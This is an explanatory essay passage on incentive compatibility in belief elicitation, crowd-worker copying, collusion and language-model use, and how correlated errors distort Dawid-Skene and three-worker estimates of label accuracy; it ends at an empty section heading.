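Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report more truthfully when they know how a truthful rule pays. They used the binarized rule, which researchers regarded as one of the best available. A participant states a probability q that an event will happen. Her chance of winning the prize is then 1 − (1 − q)² if it happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her overall chance of winning is

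1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

which is highest when q equals p. This is Brier's score turned into a chance of a prize, so it rewards honesty whatever her attitude to risk.

Such a rule is hard to test because nobody can see what a person really believes. Danz and colleagues solved this by telling participants the right answer. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn, and learned, for example, that the computer had an 8-in-10 chance of selecting the red one. They then stated the probability that it had selected red. A student who wanted the best chance of the $8 prize only had to repeat the number on the screen. Each student did this in ten rounds, and made two further guesses per round after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn.

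All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned. One group saw the chance of winning for every possible report. Another saw the same numbers and had a calculator that combined them into a single overall chance. A third read a short description of the procedure without numbers, and a fourth learned nothing more. The last group started with no numbers but after each round saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned.

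| What students learned about the payment | Wrong reports, all rounds | Wrong reports when the right answer wasn't 50% | Of these rounds, report moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy pays best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
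| Results after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| Results after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

Telling students exactly how the rule determined their pay nearly doubled the rate of wrong reports. Only 15% of the fully informed group repeated the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those who saw no payment figures. When fully informed students got the number wrong, they were off by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Confusion about the task can't explain the difference, because the group without payment figures had the same task and did much better.

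If the chance of red is 80%, a student might be tempted to report 50%. Reporting 80% gives her a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red but only 36% if it is blue, while reporting 50% gives her 75% either way. Reporting 50% looks safer, but it lowers her overall chance from 84% to 75%, an average loss of 72 cents. One student wrote that "leaving each chance at 75 percent was my best chance". Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers her overall chance by only one percentage point, an average loss of 8 cents.

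The calculator helped, especially students who did well on a test of careful reasoning, but it didn't remove the problem. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that 38% of the wrong reports in the fully informed group came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% from some other effect of the payments, such as a wish to hedge.

Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain the misreports. In theory the rule works for any attitude to risk, and students' choices in a separate test of risk attitudes didn't predict how often they misreported or moved towards 50%. The result was similar when the researchers paid by Brier's original rule in an online experiment, where 39.2% of reports were wrong among people who knew the payments and 25.6% among those who didn't. Risk attitudes again didn't predict the wrong reports. Researchers had often attributed cautious reports under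 Brier's rule to dislike of risk, and these results cast some doubt on that explanation. They are also a reason not to treat a labeller's frequent skips as a measure of r.

Hedging doesn't explain all the errors either. Students who learned the payments from their results made more mistakes as the rounds went on, but most of their late errors were towards 0% or 100%, whereas hedging would have moved their reports towards 50%. They may have noticed that a more extreme report would have paid more in the previous round.

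### Testing whether a rule works on people

Based on these results, Danz and colleagues propose that a rule should be incentive-compatible in practice as well as in theory, which they call *behavioural incentive compatibility*. They suggest two tests. In the first, the researcher explains the rule's payments to only some people and checks whether this makes them more truthful. The binarized rule failed this test.

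In the second, the researcher removes the question about beliefs and offers people only the payments. Danz and colleagues asked 162 participants to choose from 11 pairs of lottery tickets. One pair, for example, gave a 96% chance of winning if red counted and a 36% chance if blue did. The pairs were the payments that the binarized rule attaches to different reports. Participants knew that red would count with a probability of 20% or 30%, and most of them didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When the probability was 20%, about half chose a pair that was more balanced than the best one. This is a demanding test, because nobody had told them which choice was right, but the theory assumes that people choose the best pair.

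Both tests are deliberately weak. A rule could pass the first if knowing the payments raised truthful reports from 50% to 55%, and it could pass the second if 51% of people chose the best option. Failing is strong evidence that a rule's payments don't work as intended, but a rule that passes may still measure people's confidence inaccurately.

This failure also affects attempts to measure overconfidence. In a further experiment, Danz and colleagues had students add up numbers and state their chance of having come first in a group of four. When students didn't know the exact payments, men gave themselves a chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had done equally well. When students knew the payments, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The men's reports had moved towards the middle, probably without any fall in their confidence, so the measurement hid the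 difference. A requester using the same method could conclude that two groups of labellers were equally well calibrated when one was much more confident than the other.

### What later studies have found

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main finding, the pull towards 50%. Because they used the same students' reports, their result rules out some errors of analysis but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular methods of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

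The most relevant new evidence for labelling comes from people working online. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared the binarized rule with a second truthful rule and with asking people without paying them for accuracy. Under the second rule, a person states a probability, and a random draw decides whether she bets on the event or on a lottery with known odds. She does best by stating her real belief, since this gets her the better of the two bets.

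People took longer under both rules than when they were simply asked, and neither rule made their reports more accurate. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than no payment. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by the research network that published the study, adds that people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the other rule but not under the binarized one. A requester therefore couldn't fix the binarized rule just by recruiting more numerate workers.

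These results are consistent with the earlier evidence for paying in chances of a prize, because a rule can remove the effect of risk attitudes and still confuse people in other ways. Hossain and Okui's rule did better than Brier's in their experiments, and Harrison and colleagues asked whether such payments make people act as if they valued money linearly.

These experiments also don't show that payment is useless. Healy and Kagel warn that unpaid reports contain more noise and more default answers such as 50%. Participants in most of the experiments also had little reason to avoid the truth, since repeating a number from the screen takes no effort. A labeller has to study a photograph before she knows how confident she is, and she might not bother without a bonus.

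In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends asking questions whose payments people can understand immediately. To learn a person's estimate of a number, a researcher can pay her $10 if her guess is right. To learn a probability, the researcher can offer a list of choices between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a stated chance, and find the point where she switches. Healy considers it enough to explain the list in the opening instructions or an optional window, without showing all of it on the decision screen.

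### Should a requester hide the numbers?

The experiment by Danz and colleagues seems to suggest that a requester should tell workers only that honesty pays best. The researchers are uncomfortable with this, since the payments themselves are supposed to encourage honesty. It would also be difficult to sustain, because labellers may do hundreds of batches, see what they earn and discuss it with each other. In the group that saw its results after each round, the rate of wrong reports reached that of the fully informed group within four rounds.

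Withholding the details of a payment rule also requires workers to trust the requester. Only one of the 60 students who saw no numbers asked for the details afterwards, but the students were in a university laboratory where everyone received an $8 show-up fee. A labeller whose work has been rejected without explanation has less reason to believe a requester who says that honesty pays best but won't say how.

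This rapid change casts some doubt on Shah and Zhou's expectation that incentive compatibility will matter more once workers have had time to learn a rule, since experience made people in the Pittsburgh experiment less truthful. But ten rounds may be too few to judge, because Bessler's risk-neutral subjects came close to the theoretical strategy over many periods.

One clear advantage of double-or-nothing over the binarized rule is that a wrong choice costs the worker more. Danz and colleagues suggest achieving this by asking coarser questions, such as whether a belief exceeds some cutoff, and the "I'm not sure" button asks a question of this kind. With a single gold question, a worker who answers when her confidence is ten points below T loses 10% of the top bonus on average, while a ten-point error under the binarized rule costs 1% of the prize. But most questions in a real batch are not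 gold. If the gold question is one of seven, the same wrong choice on any one of them costs an average of 1.4% of the top bonus.

The mapping company could run both tests on double-or-nothing before relying on it. For the first, it would need questions where it knows how confident workers should be, such as guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random from a box of six red balls and four blue ones. Workers should be 60% sure of red, so they should guess red if the threshold is 50% and skip if it is 67%. The company could tell half the workers only that skipping earns more on average when they are less sure than the threshold, tell the other half the multipliers as well, and see which half is better at skipping the right questions.

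For the second test, the company could offer workers a choice between 40 cents for certain and a 60% chance of 80 cents. A worker who is 60% confident faces the same choice on a single gold question when T is 50%, but the test removes the need to judge a photograph or understand the multiplier. If most workers take the 40 cents, the company should not assume that a worker who skips a photograph was less than 50% sure.

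## Copying, collusion and the use of language models

A worker who understands the payment rule perfectly and cares only about money may maximise her payment, as the requester assumes, and still produce poor labels, because she may find an easier way to earn the bonus than the one the requester intended.

### Choices the requester's model leaves out

Most models of effort already include *random answering*, since a bonus has to make careful work more worthwhile than careless work. Random answering can still be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", discarded the answers of 23 out of 41 crowd workers, largely for inattention. Because all 41 had been paid, the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

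Models of effort usually leave out four other choices workers can make. One is to hold *several accounts*, so that the three opinions a requester compares all come from the same person. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that 40.8% of their 49 baseline participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, compared with none of 50 on Prolific. Different people on one network may also have related addresses, so the finding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it.

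Workers can also share answers. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) points out that a requester without known answers to check against can't detect this, presumably because honest workers agree with each other too.

Workers may also recognise gold questions. Suppose the mapping company draws the ten gold questions in each batch from a pool of 100. A worker who labels 20 batches will see each gold photograph twice on average, but each ordinary photograph only once. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites earlier research in which workers flagged repeated gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that a colluding group can exploit the limited size of a gold set.

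If careful work on all 60 photographs costs a worker 30 cents, careful work on the ten gold ones costs her only 5. Her chance of passing is the same either way, so no bonus based on the test, however large, gives her a reason to look closely at the other 50.

Finally, a worker may *hand the task to a language model*. This needs no accomplice and works on questions she has never seen before.

### A third option in the effort condition

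The effort condition compares careful work with careless clicking. Now add a cheap source of answers with accuracy m, which could be a language model or somebody else's labels. Suppose using it costs the worker nothing, and let Pₘ be her chance of passing the test with its answers. To do the task herself, she must prefer careful work to both alternatives:

b × (P₁ − P₀) ≥ c and b × (P₁ − Pₘ) ≥ c

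If the source is better than careless clicking, the second condition is harder to meet. An example is the worker who is 90% accurate when careful, at a cost of 30 cents, and who must get four of five gold questions right.

| Accuracy of the cheap source | Chance of passing with it | Smallest bonus that makes her do the task herself |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.8% | 41 cents |
| 80% | 73.7% | $1.66 |
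| 85% | 83.5% | $3.60 |
| 89% | 90.3% | about $20 |
| 90% or more | 91.9% or more | None is large enough |

If careful labels for a batch are worth $3 to the company and the base payment is $1.20, the company can afford an average bonus of $1.80. No affordable bonus will deter copying once the source workers copy from is more than about 81% accurate.

A longer test helps if the source a worker copies from is less accurate than she is. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 44, a bonus of 73 cents would be enough to deter her from copying a source that is 85% accurate. But if the source is at least as accurate as she is, she is at least as likely to pass by copying, and a bigger bonus only makes copying more profitable.

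Paying for agreement makes the problem worse. Suppose 70% of careful readers prefer one of two answers, and the company shows the answers in random order. Two attentive workers agree 58% of the time, so they earn 0.08 points per comparison under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts chance agreement. Two workers who copy a model that always gives the same reply to the same comparison agree every time and earn 0.5 points, over six times as much.

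Under the double-or-nothing rule, a worker using a language model will submit its answer whenever she thinks the probability that it is correct is above T. The requester can still infer that her confidence was above T, but she was confident in the model's answer rather than in her own judgement.

### How often workers use language models

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gave the first estimate of how often crowd workers use language models. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 46 summaries of medical abstracts for a dollar each. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT. It classified 46% of the new summaries as model-written, or 33% when the researchers required 98% certainty. Keystroke records gave some support to the stricter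 test, which flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the stricter estimate ran from 20% to 45%.

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated language model use at about a third in a study of 168 workers on Prolific. They chose summarising as the task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for models, so these figures don't apply to paid online work in general.

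Later studies looked at more typical tasks. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked workers on Prolific about their own use of AI. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 workers and compared donated ChatGPT histories with Prolific records for 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

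| Study | Date of the work | Platform | How researchers detected model use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Pasting and self-reports | 83.7% of 49 workers |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific | Pasting and self-reports | 8% of 50 workers |
| *Hybrid Panels* | June 2026 | Prolific | Self-reports | 27% of workers, for minor changes to wording |
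| Sehgal and colleagues | July 2026 | Prolific | Direct and indirect questions | 11% to 14% of workers had ever done it |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022–February 2026 | Prolific | ChatGPT histories | 1.0% of 712,930 submissions |

The last figure is so much lower partly because it counts submissions instead of people. Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 workers accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

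The ChatGPT histories are the best evidence because they show what a worker asked while a study was open. A language model sorted the conversations and agreed with a human coder on 88 of 100 submissions. The histories leave out use of other chatbots, which about three-quarters of these workers used more than once a month. But the study included only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use it on studies more than other workers do. Workers with something to hide may also have declined to share their records, although those who declined used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

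Xu and Malkin's method is less certain. They flagged workers who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using a model. This can wrongly flag someone who drafts her answers in another program, and it misses someone who retypes a model's answer. The 8% figure for Prolific represents only four people.

Self-reports are the weakest evidence of model use. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 participants on Prolific admitted using a model. In a further experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, only 11 of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of model use admitted it.

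Requesters mostly have to rely on cruder signs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written answers, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion. Speed may be a poor clue, since the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model took a median of ten minutes and the others six, though the difference was not statistically significant. Writing style can't help when workers only click on a label, such as "bridge".

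### Why don't workers use models more often?

A 1% rate is surprising if workers maximise their payment, because using AI carried very little risk of rejection. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, compared with 99.7% of the others. Where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, researchers approved all 60 of the assisted submissions on which they made a payment decision.

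Many workers may be honest, or may be protecting their accounts. For many survey questions, a model also saves no effort, because clicking on one's own opinion is quicker than asking a chatbot for one. A model can save effort in summarising a medical abstract, which may explain why estimates of model use for that task were around a third. Sehgal and colleagues also found assistance more often in longer and better-paid studies.

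A company that buys preference labels should therefore not be too reassured by the 1%, because comparing two long answers is tedious in much the same way as summarising. These studies also don't cover the professional platforms where much preference labelling now takes place.

A requester can try to make the shortcut less attractive. If using the source costs a worker k, the second condition becomes b × (P₁ − Pₘ) ≥ c − k, which can hold even when the source is as accurate as the worker, if k is large enough. In the further experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, with 720 workers on Prolific, directly asking people not to use models and showing the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific workers they asked not to use AI, but the fall from four flagged workers could easily be due to chance.

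Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of workers may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question. Some workers may have switched from one shortcut to another, as a payment maximiser would if careful work were still not worth the effort.

Prolific now offers an optional detector, but it covers only open-ended answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers. They recommend extending detection to these answers and combining evidence about each worker across studies, because a few workers account for most of the use.

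AI agents sometimes refuse to complete surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents that can fill in web pages. Google's Gemini refused to complete the survey in all 90 trials. Anthropic's Claude often completed it, but refused in all 30 trials of a version that asked respondents to answer without AI. The third agent completed that version in 7 of 30 trials.

### Payment rules that resist collusion

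Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, look for payment rules that don't let workers gain by all giving the same answer. In their example, clients report on a plumber who has an 80% chance of being good. A good plumber satisfies 90% of clients and a bad one 15%. One rule pays $1.54 when two clients both say "good", $2.62 when both say "bad", and nothing when they disagree. Honest clients average about $1.41 each, but they could each earn $2.62 if they all said "bad".

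The proposed remedy compares each report with at least three others and pays most when all but one of them agree with it. With four clients, the formulas give about $6.29 for saying "good" when exactly two of the other three do, and $12.36 for saying "bad" when exactly two of the other three do. If all four give the same answer, they earn nothing, while a client who gives a different answer from the other three earns a small amount. Honest clients earn about $1.82 on average. Gao and colleagues included a similar rule in their candy game, and no group settled on honest reporting, so removing the bad equilibria doesn't ensure that people reach the honest one.

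This rule works only if the conspirators all follow the same plan. If one person controls all four accounts, she can say "bad" three times and "good" once, which earns her about $37 whatever the plumber did. Four honest clients would expect about $7.30 between them. Jurca and Faltings show that no payment rule can prevent collusion when everyone takes part and can share the proceeds, and one person with several accounts shares them automatically. Payment rules can do better if some workers stay honest or if the conspirators can't pay each other.

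Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification*, consider good workers who pass their tasks to cheaper, weaker ones, much as a worker today might pass tasks to a language model. In their mechanism, the requester adjusts pay and the number of tasks to make passing tasks on unprofitable. Preventing collusion costs money, so the requester is sometimes no better off hiring more workers. Li and colleagues tested the mechanism only in simulations and assumed that each worker's quality is fixed, which is no longer true once workers can use a model.

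*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022) concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible, but that a rule should at least not encourage it. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* proposes that the requester occasionally buy a costly but accurate check, using a program that learns when the check is worth buying.

### Gold questions that a model can also answer

The requester can make gold questions harder to recognise by generating new ones automatically, so that they don't repeat, and by making them look like ordinary questions, as Liu and colleagues recommend. Both measures give a worker who wants the bonus a reason to be careful throughout the batch.

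Neither measure does much about language models, and Liu and colleagues' other requirement, that the answers be highly certain, may make the problem worse. A language model is likely to do well on such questions, so it could pass the test easily and still differ from people on the close calls that the company is paying to learn about.

### Paying only for what a model doesn't supply

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the requester use a model to label the questions and reward workers only for information beyond the model's answers. The requester groups the questions by the model's label and applies correlated agreement within each group, so workers earn points when their answers to the same question match and lose points when their answers to different questions match.

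Suppose a model prefers the first answer in every comparison in a group. In half of the comparisons, 90% of careful readers agree with it, and in the other half readers are evenly split. Two honest workers agree 66% of the time on the same comparison and 58% of the time on different ones, so they average 0.08 points. A worker who copies the model always says "first", so she matches her colleague equally often on the same comparison and on different ones, and averages zero.

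The rule reliably favours honest work over copying or guessing if, after accounting for the model's label, two people agree with each other more than two copies of a model do, and more than a model and a person do. Zhang and colleagues found that this condition held in their data when the requester used the same model as the cheats. Using a different model often left more of the cheats' agreement unexplained, and a requester doesn't know which models its workers use. The rule needs much stronger conditions to deter a worker who forms her own opinion and then blends it with the model's label, and those conditions generally failed.

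To test the rule, they replaced some real labellers with simulated cheats, including some who copied GPT-4. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen real labeller would outscore a randomly chosen cheat. On preference labels collected through Prolific, this was 85% under the rule, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. The language models they used are much weaker than those available to workers now.

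The rule would work badly for the mapping company. Suppose half its photographs show bridges, its workers are 95% accurate, and its model is 99% accurate. Honest workers average 0.405 points per photograph without the model's labels, but 0.016 once the company takes those labels into account, because the workers' labels then add so little information. The company would have to pay about 25 times as much per point to cover the same effort.

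### When a model's label is good enough

At that point the mapping company might reasonably ask whether it needs people to label its photographs at all. If it only wants to know which ones show bridges, a correct label is equally useful whoever produced it. The copying worker then does wrong mainly by charging for something the company could have bought directly for less, and perhaps by selling it the same answer three times as three independent votes.

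Some evidence supports this view. Veselovsky and colleagues found that the summaries they identified as model-written kept 40.1% of the essential keywords, while the others kept 31.2%. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. Models agreed with the human labels about as well as human labellers agreed with each other, and the 165 crowd workers agreed with those labels less.

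But the model-written summaries were also much more alike, which matters to anyone who wants to know how people differ. For example, a developer who buys preference labels to learn what people like has not got what it paid for if it receives a model's guesses, even if most of them are right.

People who review a model's labels don't necessarily judge independently of the model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 labellers worked on subjective tasks. Seeing a model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against those labels raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

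## How a wrong worker model distorts estimates of label quality

When workers copy from each other or from a language model, the mapping company gets worse labels than it paid for. It may also fail to notice, because the usual ways of estimating accuracy rely on the same assumptions about workers as the payment rule.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure how often people made mistakes in compiling patient records when nobody knew the true responses. The unknowns in their model are the share of cases for which each answer is true and, for each worker, a table of how likely she is to choose each label for each true answer.

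If the mapping company knew which photographs showed bridges, it could fill in the tables by counting. If it knew the tables, it could work out which photographs probably showed bridges. It knows neither, so the method outlined earlier starts from a provisional probability for each photograph and alternates between two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Treat the current probabilities as if they were true, and estimate the overall share of bridges and each worker's table.
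2. Use the tables to recalculate the probability for each photograph.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that a photograph shows a bridge is proportional to

share of bridges × P(worker 1's label | bridge) × P(worker 2's label | bridge) × …

and the company does the same calculation for "not a bridge", then scales the two results to add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that fits the bridge job. Suppose 20% of photographs show bridges. Worker 1 says "bridge" for 75% of bridges and 40% of other scenes, worker 2 for 65% and 30%, and worker 3 for 90% and 20%. For one photograph, workers 1 and 2 say "bridge" and worker 3 disagrees. Multiplying the share of each kind of scene by the probabilities of these three answers gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for a bridge and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for another scene.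 The probability of a bridge is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three workers said "bridge". In the next round of step 1, this photograph counts as 0.11 of a bridge and 0.89 of another scene.

Dawid and Skene's procedure assumes that each worker's error rates are the same for every photograph of a given kind, and that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. It has no term for money or effort, so it doesn't assume that workers maximise their payment.

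The rational worker model seems to give the company a reason to believe those two conditions. A worker who wants to maximise her payment and can't tell which questions are gold has the same reason to be careful on all of them, so her accuracy should be steady. If careful work is her best choice, she will do it herself, so her errors should be independent of other workers' errors. The conditions could also hold for workers with other motives. But if the company believes them only because of the worker model, a mistake in that model can make its estimates of label quality wrong.

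### Three workers and three averages

With three workers and yes-or-no questions, the company can estimate accuracy without repeating any steps. Code "bridge" as +1 and "not a bridge" as −1, and suppose worker i is right with probability aᵢ whichever answer is true. Multiply her label by the true answer. The product is +1 when she is right and −1 when she is wrong, so its average is

aᵢ − (1 − aᵢ) = 2aᵢ − 1

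The company can't calculate this, because it doesn't know the true answers. It can multiply two workers' labels by each other. Since the true answer is +1 or −1, its square is always 1, so the product of two labels equals the product of the two workers' "right or wrong" scores. If their errors are independent, its average is

m₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give m₁₃ and m₂₃ in the same way. Multiplying m₁₂ by m₁₃ and dividing by m₂₃ leaves only worker 1's accuracy:

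(2a₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ ÷ m₂₃

The company takes the positive square root, which assumes the worker does better than a coin flip. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derives the method in this form. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) gives an equivalent formula based on how often each pair of workers agrees.

For example, if all three workers are 70% accurate, each average is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The formula gives 2a₁ − 1 = √0.16 = 0.4, so a₁ = 70%, which is correct.

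### When two workers share a source

Now suppose that workers 1 and 2 share a source. All three workers are still 70% accurate, but worker 2 copies about 40% of her labels from worker 1. This raises the average product of their labels from 0.16 to 0.50. The averages for the other two pairs stay at 0.16. The estimates become:

- for workers 1 and 2, ½ + ½√(0.50 × 0.16 ÷ 0.16) = 0.85
- for worker 3, ½ + ½√(0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.50) = 0.61

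The only worker whose labels are fully independent now looks by far the worst. If the company dismissed the worker with the lowest estimate, it would keep the two who share their answers.

The error is even larger when the company judges the final labels, because it also treats the votes of workers 1 and 2 as independent evidence.

| How the three workers voted | Share of photographs | Company's estimate that the majority is right | True probability |
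|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45.5% | 98% | 88% |
| Workers 1 and 2 outvote worker 3 | 29.5% | 96% | 58% |
| Worker 3 sides with one of the others | 25% | 61% | 70% |
| All photographs | 100% | 88% | 75% |

Out of 10,000 photographs, the company expects about 1,200 wrong labels and gets 2,500.

The company could not tell from these three workers' labels that its estimates were wrong. There are three averages and three unknown accuracies, so the wrong estimates fit the data perfectly. The Dawid–Skene procedure can produce the same estimates for the same reason.

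With a fourth worker, the company can check whether all errors are independent. If they are, m₁₂ × m₃₄ must equal m₁₃ × m₂₄, because both are the product of the same four numbers. If worker 4 is also 70% accurate and works alone, the two products here are 0.080 and 0.026. The company could easily detect that difference over thousands of photographs, but in a single batch of 50 it could be due to chance.

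With more workers, the company can also estimate each person's accuracy from many different groups of three. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) extends the method to larger crowds in which not everybody labels every item. Fu and colleagues suggest taking the mean or median of these estimates. If only one pair shares a source, the median is right for everyone once there are six workers, because most of the groups used to estimate each worker's accuracy then leave out at least one of the pair. The median can be wrong if half the crowd uses the same source.

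### Shared difficulty and empty agreement

Workers' errors can be correlated even when no one copies. Suppose that half the photographs are clear and half are foggy, and that three careful workers, each working alone, are 95% accurate on the clear ones and 65% accurate on the foggy ones. Their overall accuracy is 80%, but the three-worker formula estimates it at 83.5%. The company will therefore expect the majority to be right 92.7% of the time, but the majority will be right 85.5% of the time. The error in estimated label accuracy is 7.2 percentage points, about twice the 3.5-point error in estimated worker accuracy.

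Joglekar and colleagues used three datasets, from image comparison, image filtering and students grading each other's assignments. In all three, workers agreed completely on some questions and hardly at all on others, so their errors were positively correlated. Even so, the method's intervals for workers' error rates mostly contained the measured rates at least as often as they should have.

That result is less reassuring about ordinary differences in difficulty than it may seem. In the image-filtering data, the researchers took the majority's answer as correct, so an error shared by most workers would have counted as correct too. The image-comparison task had only 48 questions. For three workers who are each 80% accurate, an estimate from 48 questions has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a bias of three or four points could easily go unnoticed.

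The most extreme distortion comes from an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone marks every photograph "not a bridge", the product of any two labels is +1, so every worker's estimated accuracy is 100%. If half the photographs show bridges, their true accuracy is 50%.

Workers who click at random can also appear accurate. In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) replaced some real judgements about whether one sentence follows from another with random labels. Two standard estimators, one of the Dawid–Skene type, then overstated the accuracy of the combined labels by as much as 0.45. Accuracy in this test could range only from 0.5 to 1, so labels hardly better than coin flips must have appeared about 95% accurate. The estimators infer the true answers that best explain the labels, so agreement that arose by chance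 can presumably raise the estimated accuracy.

### How many votes ten judges are worth

The errors of workers 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.40. Recent measurements on language models suggest that this figure is not unusual, so the example may matter in practice. Language models now do some labelling, and some workers consult them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two answers and compared their errors. They summarise a group of n judges by its effective size,

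n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In their main group of ten, which consisted of five small open models with two kinds of prompt each, ρ was 0.21. The ten judges therefore gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an effective size of 2.0 to 2.4 for language-model panels.

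The errors of more accurate models were no more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91% to 93% accurate on one dataset. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did. If the mapping company's three workers each consult a different leading chatbot, the company may not have three independent opinions.

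Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective size measures how much information is lost, not how accurate the majority will be. The three leading models had an effective size of only 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A group of eleven that mixed strong and weak models had an effective size of 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time. A requester should care about independence mainly because it determines how much she can trust agreement among judges, and she may still prefer three very accurate judges who share their few mistakes.

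### A gold score that applies only to gold questions

Gold questions avoid the problem of shared errors, but they measure accuracy only on gold questions. Suppose a worker recognises 60% of them, perhaps because she has seen them before. She is careful on those and 95% accurate. On everything else, including the gold questions she doesn't recognise, she hurries and is 55% accurate. Her gold score will average

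0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 55% = 79%

although her accuracy on the photographs the company wants to learn about is 55%. If all three workers behave like this and their errors are independent, the company will expect the majority to be right 88.6% of the time. The true figure is 57.5%, which means about 4,250 wrong labels out of 10,000 instead of 1,140.

A longer test doesn't help. With more gold questions of the same kind, her score will only settle more firmly on 79%.

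The company could notice the problem by comparing gold scores with agreement. Two independent workers who are 79% accurate should agree on 67% of ordinary photographs, but these workers will agree on only 50.5%. A few hundred photographs would be enough to show the gap. But if the two workers also copied about a third of their answers from each other, they would agree 67% of the time, which would seem to confirm the model even though two of its premises were false.

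### Why accuracy does not carry over to a new payment rule

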